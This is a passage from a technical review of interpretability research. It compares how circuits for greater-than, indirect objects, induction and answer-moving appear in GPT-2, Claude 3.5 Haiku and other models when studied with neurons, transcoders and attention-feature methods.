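The GPT-2 studies and the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku used different models and different methods, so either change could explain a difference in the findings. A few studies allow a cleaner comparison because they change the tool but keep the model, or at least the task. The most useful ones return to a GPT-2 circuit in which MLP layers perform most of the computation, because transcoders replace those layers.

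### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 such sentences, built from 120 nouns and several hundred start years. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability of end year $y$, their score is

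$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it never considers an impossible year.

They found the circuit by path patching with a second version of each sentence, in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally helps to rule out years up to 32 stops doing so when it receives 01. The circuit consists of the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, and seven attention heads. Head 9.1 feeds MLP 9, while heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 feed MLP 8. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. From the final position, the heads attend to the start year, and their output raises that year's logit above every other token's. They work much like name movers, except that the number they move is an input for the MLP layers rather than the answer.

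MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first fifty of them. MLP 8 acts mainly through these later MLPs. Patching its paths through them lowered performance by 39%, while patching its direct path to the output lowered it by 14%.

Hanna and colleagues also looked inside MLP 10. For most of its 3,072 neurons, patching the neuron alone had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computes "greater than" by itself, because a neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores to the output and can only make that pattern stronger or weaker. Moving the cutoff from 32 to 57 therefore takes several neurons with different patterns. Together, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of the right cutoff.

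The circuit scored 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's performance, when all other paths received the 01 sentences. The same circuit handled a price range ("from $ 17YY to $ 17"), but GPT-2 also used it for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where the model wrongly predicted later years. Hanna and colleagues therefore left open whether the MLPs compare numbers or retrieve a memorised list of later years for each start year.

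### Greater-than with transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with an ordinary transcoder and ran all 100 two-digit start years through it. They ranked features by how much their activation varied across the prompts. Each of the top features was active for a range of start years and raised the logits of the years that followed, and head 9.1 again supplied the year. A few features recovered most of the model's performance, and they did better than the same number of neurons until the 24th feature was added. That feature raised the logits of all years about equally, and performance fell sharply once it was included.

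The closest parallel to the work on Claude is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2025, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens. The transcoder has 589,824 features, about 79 of which are active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results.

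The team drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten likeliest next tokens. They then ran the prompt with every other two-digit start year and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of each possible end year. These are some of the features they picked out:

| Feature | Start years it responds to | End years it favours |
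|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost any | above 12 weakly, above 60 strongly |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | under 27 | low years, against the task |
| 399423 | odd | even |
| 456115 | certain years | multiples of 5 |
| 475549 | mostly those ending in 1 | those ending in 2 |

The graph broadly matches the original study. It runs from "11" to the final position, and its most influential features favour larger numbers. One of these features is also active before large prices and percentages, which fits the original circuit's success on the price prompt.

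The details look very different. Feature 425104, the strongest contributor to "18", favours 62 even when the start year is 90. It helps on most prompts but doesn't respond to the start year. Features 461858 and 349410 do depend on the start year, but they cover so few years that GPT-2 would need many more like them to handle the rest. The parity feature, 399423, has no obvious connection to the task, yet it ranked sixth of 146 contributors to "20". In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposites, but the only support for this is a set of example texts.

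Some of the difference comes from how the two teams chose features. Ranking by variation across start years, as Dunefsky and colleagues did, favours features that track the start year. Ranking by influence on one prompt also picks up features that would be equally active on any other prompt. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. A feature's layer can also be misleading. Feature 425104 is at layer 8, whereas the original study found the greater-than pattern only in MLPs 9 to 11. Because it is a cross-layer feature, it may represent computation that GPT-2 does in later layers.

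The scores in the table come from activations and decoder weights, so they measure what a feature writes, not how GPT-2 would behave without it. They are also sometimes inconsistent with the texts that activate a feature most. For instance, feature 349410 is active before many numbers under 30 in ordinary text.

### How sparse features break up geometry

The narrow features may be pieces of a smoother structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that they represent a number $a$ roughly as

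$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine coordinates in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair puts the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock face, and the first coordinate stretches the circles into a helix.

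A model can add numbers on a circle by rotating. With period 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is the same angle as 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, one of the three models, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the final position, a group of MLP layers builds the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, nearly as much as patching in the whole residual stream at that position (8.34).

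Attribution graphs of addition do not recover the helix. In their multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs instead contain "lookup table features", each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs. They also report that transcoders can "shatter" a model's geometry.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that numbers lie on a circle of radius one. A transcoder feature reads one direction, at angle $\theta_0$, and is active above a threshold $\tau$:

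$$\cos(\theta - \theta_0) > \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the feature is active within about 26° of its direction. This covers a single last digit on the period-10 circle and 15 consecutive numbers, such as 4 to 18, on the period-100 circle. The transcoder could keep the circles intact by giving each coordinate its own features, but up to nine of them would be active on every number. One feature dedicated to a single number or a small range can supply the same output. Because training penalises active features and does not reward keeping neighbouring numbers next to each other, a transcoder with enough features will tend to learn dedicated ones.

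The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), their features are one-dimensional even where the model's structure is curved. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most of the feature sets tested on years had separate features for the last digit and the decade.

The helix could account for some of the oddest features in GPT-2 small, because its periods of 2, 5 and 10 correspond to parity, multiples of 5 and last digits. This link is a guess, since Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues did find the start years arranged in order along a curve in the model's activations, but removing the directions that contain the curve barely changed performance.

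The smooth account may not be the true one either. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival study by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), which concluded, without using a transcoder, that models do arithmetic with many heuristics in individual neurons. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question open for rhymes, where models seem to find a word that rhymes with "bent" partly through features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives evidence that some fragments come from splitting one real unit. It describes two features in a Gemma transcoder that both match the same neuron, with slightly shifted responses, although such splitting was rare.

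### Indirect objects, feature by feature

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also re-examined the IOI circuit, using features instead of whole heads. It used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small's attention layers and transcoders for its MLPs. It also broke attention scores down into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for Claude a year later.

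Their features fall into groups that match the known classes of heads. Some copy the name, as the name-mover heads do, and others determine which name to retrieve, as the S-inhibition heads do. Some of their heads differ from those in Wang and colleagues' circuit (of their three previous-token heads, only 2.2 appears in it), but the stages are the same.

Studying features also revealed a distinction that studying attention heads had missed. When the sentence begins "When John and Mary", a feature marks "Mary" as the name after "and". At the second "John", an induction feature encodes that "and" followed the first one. At the final "to", the model uses this information to retrieve the name after "and". When the sentence begins "When Mary and John", the same method would retrieve "John", which is wrong. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for a likely main character, and the model uses that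 feature to retrieve the name. Ge and colleagues describe the two circuits as made of completely different features, which overstates the contrast, since both use the same features for the individual words and for the position after "John". They analysed each circuit on a single example prompt and call their interpretation non-rigorous.

Wang and colleagues had concluded that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position pointer, probably the distance between the two "John"s. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the role of "and" on many prompts. But the features that mattered most in layer 5, which contains several induction heads, indicated whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

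To check this without relying on the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version they changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two "John"s, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

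The pointer therefore mostly doesn't encode distance. Wang and colleagues' swapping experiments could not have revealed this, because reversing two names joined by "and" changes both their positions and which one follows "and". This means that anyone looking for the IOI algorithm in Claude should look for features that describe a name's place in a phrase, and might miss it by searching for a count of tokens.

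### A Claude circuit in raw neurons

Arora and colleagues did the reverse, looking for a finding from Claude with a simpler tool. Attribution graphs had shown an intermediate "Texas" step when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MLP neurons and no transcoder.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold for influence on the output. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match those from Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron down or up could switch the top answer from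 the capital to the state in most cases.

The researchers knew which six groups they were looking for and set aside more than 200 neurons, which makes the close match less impressive. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the "Texas" step exists in a different model and without trained features. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoder graphs of Gemma-2-2B also contain the step, so it does not depend on Claude's scale either.

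Neurons looked like a poor unit for circuits partly because of how researchers measured them. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller by using the activations inside an MLP, before the layer mixes them into its output. They suggest that the gated MLPs in newer models may also help keep neurons sparse. GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, which might be one reason transcoder features did better than neurons in the greater-than study.

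### What can be put down to scale

In the following cases, how fragmented a model's computation looks varies more with the tool than with the model's size. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs of addition contain many narrow heuristics, whereas the original GPT-2 circuits have a few components with clear functions. But GPT-2 small also looks fragmented when researchers examine it with a cross-layer transcoder, and models about fifty times its size look tidy when researchers patch a fitted helix into many prompts.

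Claude may still be more fragmented than GPT-2, but showing this would require comparable transcoders on both models and the same task. The existing transcoders differ too much, since Haiku's has about three times as many features active per token. The March 2025 graphs lack attention heads because of the method, not the model's scale. Ge and colleagues also described IOI in features, but they could trace those features to particular heads because their method kept track of the heads.

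A difference between two models is better evidence about scale if it appears when the same tool is used on both, or if two unrelated tools both show it. Few comparisons with Claude meet either condition. The most direct comparison would be to patch Claude 3.5 Haiku head by head, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small, but outside researchers cannot do this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

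## Induction: from matching tokens to matching concepts

The induction claim is the easiest of the five to check in a production model because researchers know how the weights of small models implement the algorithm. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses its induction heads to identify a repeated name rather than to copy text, so plain copying provides better evidence.

### Two heads, one after the other

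Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction algorithm from the weights of a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Given the text "A B … A", a previous-token head in the first layer records at B that the preceding token was A. When the model reaches the second A, an induction head in the second layer uses that record to find B and copies it as the predicted next token.

In symbols, let $x_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $M$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the residual stream at $j$ contains $x_j + M x_{j-1}$. Leaving out smaller terms, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

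$$s_{ij} \approx x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K M\, x_{j-1}$$

Training makes the right-hand term large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. The left-hand term, which compares the current token with the token at $j$ that the head might attend to, has little influence on where an induction head attends. The token at $j$ matters only afterwards, when the OV circuit copies it. One layer is not enough to match the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$, because without $M$ the score depends only on the tokens at $i$ and $j$.

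Weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave models the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row and looked for heads that showed both prefix matching and copying. A head does prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and copying if it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words likely to come next in ordinary text.

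A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head performs induction, but not which algorithm it uses. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and brings back that copy's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This works in GPT-2 because the model adds position information to the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

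### What forms during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, as the loss (prediction error) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

In models with more than one layer, the gain rose suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never gained much.

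To get evidence beyond timing, the team changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current token's key. This gives a single head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

Ablations gave the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on large models. The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models therefore rested mainly on correlation. They acknowledged that larger models might form other kinds of heads that work together during the same stretch of training,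 which would produce the same correlation in timing.

Olsson and colleagues also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but matched more loosely on real text. One attended from a sentence in one language to the word that came next in an earlier translation of it. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, whereas a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. Later layers may have to finish the translation. Another head matched two-word phrases by type. At "January bird" it attended mainly to the earlier "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird". On a range of such puzzles, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads run the same algorithm on more abstract features, but in 2022 they had no way to see what the heads were matching.

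### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The March 2025 attribution graph for this prompt traced the completion back to the first "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended there. QK attributions let Kamath and colleagues look for both steps of the induction algorithm seen in small models.

The analysis began at the end of the prompt, with the edges into the "Sally" logit and the "say Sally" features that feed it. A small set of attention heads carried these edges. The QK attributions for these heads combined two heuristics, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles. The second is close to the small-model rule but broader, since the small-model rule would look for a token preceded by "Aunt" and would not match a name that came after "Uncle".

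The researchers next looked for the step that marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt". Many edges ran from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and in most of them an "Aunt" feature at the first position activated a "last token was Aunt" feature at the second. The same few heads carried nearly all of the strong edges. Claude therefore has the previous-token step, and the features for an aunt's or uncle's name presumably build on its output.

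These heads seem more selective than GPT-2 small's previous-token heads, which attend one position back even on random tokens. In Claude, the main contribution to the attention score came from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with features for a title before a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". This suggests that a name attends to its title. But Kamath and colleagues set the effect of position aside in this analysis, so the heads could have a plain preference for the preceding token that doesn't appear in their list. Running these heads on random tokens would help show whether the models differ or the method missed this preference.

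Position also matters when a text mentions several people with titles, a case they did not study. Claude then has to pick the right one, and the features for aunts' and uncles' names would be active on more than one of them.

To test the account, the researchers took the heads that carried most of the information between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the keys that these heads computed, so the rest of the model received the features unchanged. Claude then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

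The intervention removed the link to this particular aunt without breaking the model or erasing the meaning of "Aunt", since Claude still continued with a name that suits an aunt. Unlike the steering experiments of March 2025, the test also let attention change, but it covers only one sentence.

### Several matches at once

In a second prompt, the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude answers "Sue". Here Kamath and colleagues found two separate reasons for the heads to attend to the first "Sue", plus some weaker ones:

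| | Key at "Sue": token after "Mary" | Key at "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query at the second "Mary": "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query at the second "Mary": name of an aunt or uncle** | weak | strong |

The top-left entry is induction exactly as in the two-layer model, because the current token matches a mark for the previous one. The bottom-right entry matches on a concept. The other two entries are weak, so the two matches are independent. If the heads compared only one property, the table would have rank one, with each entry equal to a row number times a column number. Two large entries on the diagonal would then require at least one of the others to be large. Since neither is, the rank must be at least two.

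The matches add up in the attention score, and the softmax exponentiates the score, so their effects on the attention weights multiply. Suppose each match adds 2 to the score of "Sue". One match makes its weight about 7 times larger relative to a position with no match ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and both together make it about 55 times larger ($e^4 \approx 54.6$). A model can combine several weak clues into a firm choice this way, without any one head testing for the whole phrase. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification", since other pairs contributed as well, including a query bias that favoured names in general.

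An independent method supports the general idea. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint query-key space into interpretable low-rank parts. Attention scores are high when features of the query and key align within these parts.

Induction heads in small models also do more than match a single token. Kissane and colleagues asked why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, and found that some match a long run of preceding tokens and others a short one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, with thousands of narrower units that each write in a single direction. One unit performs induction only for the word "you". Its query side responds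 to the current token, such as "thank" or "with", and its key side responds to an earlier "you" that came right after the same token. The original model spreads this function almost equally over two induction heads.

The unit's key depends on the token it is about to copy, which the two-layer account treats as irrelevant to attention. Other units handle last names, abbreviations or Italian text, and together they could look like the all-purpose induction heads of the earlier studies. But He and colleagues trained their units to be narrow, so part of this specialisation may come from the method, as with the greater-than features.

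### When "gleam" matches "dream"

The Aunt prompts show what a few heads did on two sentences. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. They ranked the heads by induction score, a head's average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier copy, measured on ordinary documents. Claude has induction heads throughout its layers. Those in the early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. The induction score misses this looser matching because it counts only identical tokens.

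One of the looser heads was strongly active on a poem. Some of its attention was ordinary induction, from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". Its strongest attention, however, was from the word "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream".

The QK attributions explain the match. The top query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. These replace the literal-induction features "current token is X" and "token after X". The OV circuit worked as it does in literal induction, turning a feature for the current token, here a line break, into a feature for saying that token. The head predicts a new line after "gleam" because a new line followed the last word that rhymed with it.

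Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of different lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". Olsson and colleagues had guessed that abstract induction heads would both match and copy abstract features. The rhyming head supports only the matching half of that guess, because it copies a line break literally. Literal copying works for line breaks in a poem, but it could not translate a sentence, because the head would reproduce the word in the wrong language.

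### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that could fill this gap. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, four open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. Many words take up several tokens. For example, "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time can only supply the next token, while a head that copies the whole word should also help with the one after that.

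Each prompt contained random tokens, then a multi-token word, then the same random tokens again. Each head's output at the last random token, just before the word should reappear, was patched into a run whose prompt had a different first half. If this made the word's *second* token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. A comparison test replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token alone.

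The two tests picked out largely different heads, and their scores were not correlated. Token-level heads attended to the next token, like ordinary induction heads. Concept-level heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where earlier studies suggest models gather its meaning. A few heads did both to some extent.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group while the models completed lists of ten words. Without the token-level heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept-level heads, it copied nonsense as before but did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, so either group of heads was enough for that. The other models gave similar results, although those for Pythia were less clear.

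The errors are more informative than the scores. With 32 token-level heads ablated, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a Python loop, rewrote it as a one-line list comprehension with the same meaning.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept-level heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then patched them into a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". These heads seem to copy a word's meaning, while other components determine the language. This is consistent with what Olsson and colleagues found for their translation head, which matched well but did little by itself to raise the right word's logit.

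Feucht and colleagues call the two routes independent. The distinction is less clear in Claude, where the same heads made both the literal and the conceptual match in the Mary Sue prompt, and the rhyming head handles "I'm" as well as "gleam". In the open models, concept-level heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers and token-level heads were more likely to appear late, whereas Luger and colleagues found literal copying early in Claude. But Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the output, which may favour late heads, while Luger and colleagues ranked them by their attention. Until someone applies one measure to both, the difference in order is only weak evidence that the models differ.

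### How much of the algorithm recurred

Claude performs induction by completing a phrase based on an earlier, similar one. The steering test shows that this process causes it to output "Sally".

The algorithm also recurs, and the evidence is better than for most motifs because it includes the QK circuit. Earlier heads add information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. Later heads use that information to attend to "Sally", and their OV circuits carry the name forward. This is K-composition, as in the two-layer model, but the heads compare different information. Token identity is one feature among many, so exact token matching is a special case of feature matching. This would also explain why the looser heads of Olsson and colleagues passed the random-token test, since random text has no rhymes or translations and little besides token identity to match.

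The standard test for induction heads detects only exact matches, whatever the size of the model, so its results do not justify concluding that GPT-2 small matches tokens and Claude matches concepts. Larger models may well match more abstract features, as the examples from the 13-billion-parameter model suggest, but this test cannot measure that trend.

In Claude, a small set of attention heads performs each of the two steps. The HeadVis results also show that some of these heads perform induction on ordinary text, not only on a chosen prompt. Claude does not seem to rely on a single pair of heads, although the two-layer model can.

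### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Later work has given less support to the larger claim of Olsson and colleagues. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including four sizes of GPT-2. Function-vector heads are those from which researchers can extract a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the antonym". Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without examples.

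To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten worked examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer. They compared the top 2% of heads on this measure with the top 2% on induction. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

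Ablating induction heads made the models worse at learning tasks from examples. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so some of the damage could have come from heads that do both. Each ablation was therefore repeated while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

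The conflict with the 2022 results arises mostly because the two studies used "in-context learning" to mean different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with examples. When Yin and Steinhardt also computed Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less so as models grew. This suggests that induction heads do help models use a long text, but most people mean a different ability when they say that a model learns from its prompt.

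Studies also use the word "induction" differently. Yin and Steinhardt scored it on repeated random tokens, so they counted only exact matching. The 2022 hypothesis also covered looser matching, which some function-vector heads may do. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the top concept-level induction head was also the top function-vector head. They cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads". But when Feucht and colleagues patched the two groups of heads between translation prompts, the concept-level heads changed which word the model translated, and the function-vector heads changed the language it answered in.

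Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads through training and found many that changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, but none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. If so, the sudden formation of induction heads early in training could matter for learning from examples in the prompt, even though those heads contribute little to it in the finished model.

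This question is open for Claude. The Aunt prompts and the poem involve completing a phrase or a line, not inferring a task from examples, and Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning among the topics they still want to study with QK attributions.

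## Moving the answer to where it is needed

A prompt often contains the right answer, but the answer has to be at the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Only attention heads can move it there. In the mover motif, something marks the right source, a head's QK circuit uses the mark to attend to that source, and the head's OV circuit copies the content to the output position. An induction head fits this description, and its mark indicates that a token came after an earlier copy of the current token. The name movers in the IOI circuit instead rely on a signal in their queries that directs their attention away from the repeated name. If the motif is general, movers should also appear in tasks with other marks and content.

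### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether GPT-2 uses its IOI circuit for a task that looks unrelated. GPT-2 small performed too poorly on the second task, so they used GPT-2 medium. They first traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found all the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had described, clearing up that group's inconclusive first look at the model.

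In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example comes first to show the format. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

The circuit begins much like the one for IOI, with duplicate-token and induction heads detecting that "pencil" occurs twice. "Content gatherer" heads, mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, then attend from the final position to the question and bring back information about "color" and "pencil". This changes the queries of the mover heads, which attend to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those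 layers left it at 49.9%.

Most of the movers were the same heads in both tasks, although their importance differed. Head 18.5 mattered much more for names, and 15.14 mattered most for colours. Among the top 2% of heads for each task, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 distinct heads (78%). The IOI circuit alone used three inhibition heads (the S-inhibition heads of the earlier study) and a negative mover, while three content gatherers appeared only in the colour circuit. The percentage depends on the 2% cutoff, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

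The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours and so gave the movers no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads attended. Better evidence is that the movers attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The inhibition heads can therefore steer the movers in a task where they normally don't help, so this part of the circuit is not specific to names.

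### Letters in acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, found attention heads in GPT-2 small that move single letters. They gave the model 800 invented names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which it should continue with "W", "V" and "Z", one token at a time. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter, and a gap of that size makes the right letter about nine times as likely.

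To find the circuit, the researchers changed the current word, the earlier words or the earlier letters of the acronym, and patched the resulting activations into normal runs. The circuit they found has eight heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, GPT-2 did the task as well as before. Four of the eight heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) are "letter movers", which attend from the end of the prompt to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. The MLP layers were not relevant to the task.

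Comparing head numbers shows that five of the eight heads also belong to Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. In that circuit, 9.9 is a name mover, 10.10 is a backup name mover, 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads, and 5.8 is an induction head. The strongest letter mover, 8.11, is not in the IOI circuit, but it carries the start year in the greater-than circuit.

García-Carrasco and colleagues checked that the letter movers copy by passing the embedding of each capital letter through the heads' OV circuits. The copying was barely visible in 8.11 alone, the most important of the four heads, but clear when they summed over all four. A capital with a space before it, as at the start of a word, then raised the logit of the same capital without a space.

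The letter movers also have to attend to the right word. For the second and third letters, the letter just written helps to identify it. The first letter has no such clue, so the model has to determine which word comes first. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Swapping how strongly certain heads attended from those two words to the start of the text did change where the letter movers attended, mostly for the first letter. This attention can serve as a measure of position because it generally weakens further into a text, as later tokens have more positions to attend to.

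The natural counterpart seems to be the attribution graph by Ameisen and colleagues for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which comes from 18L, the small research model, not from Claude. In that graph, MLP features at the final position amplify the information that attention heads bring there and, mostly from layer 13 on, combine the letters.

Differences between the two tasks may explain why the larger model appears to rely on MLP layers where GPT-2 small needed only heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words whose first letter is a separate token, so a head could copy it directly, and GPT-2 wrote one letter at a time. In 18L, the features on "Digital" respond to the whole word. The model has to work out that the word starts with D and then merge three letters into the single token "DAG", and heads that only copy could do neither. The graph also shows heads only as part of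 its edges, and it leaves out how 18L finds the right words, which the position signal explains in GPT-2.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the methods of the GPT-2 studies to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind research model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The paper studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in six subjects where Chinchilla did well.

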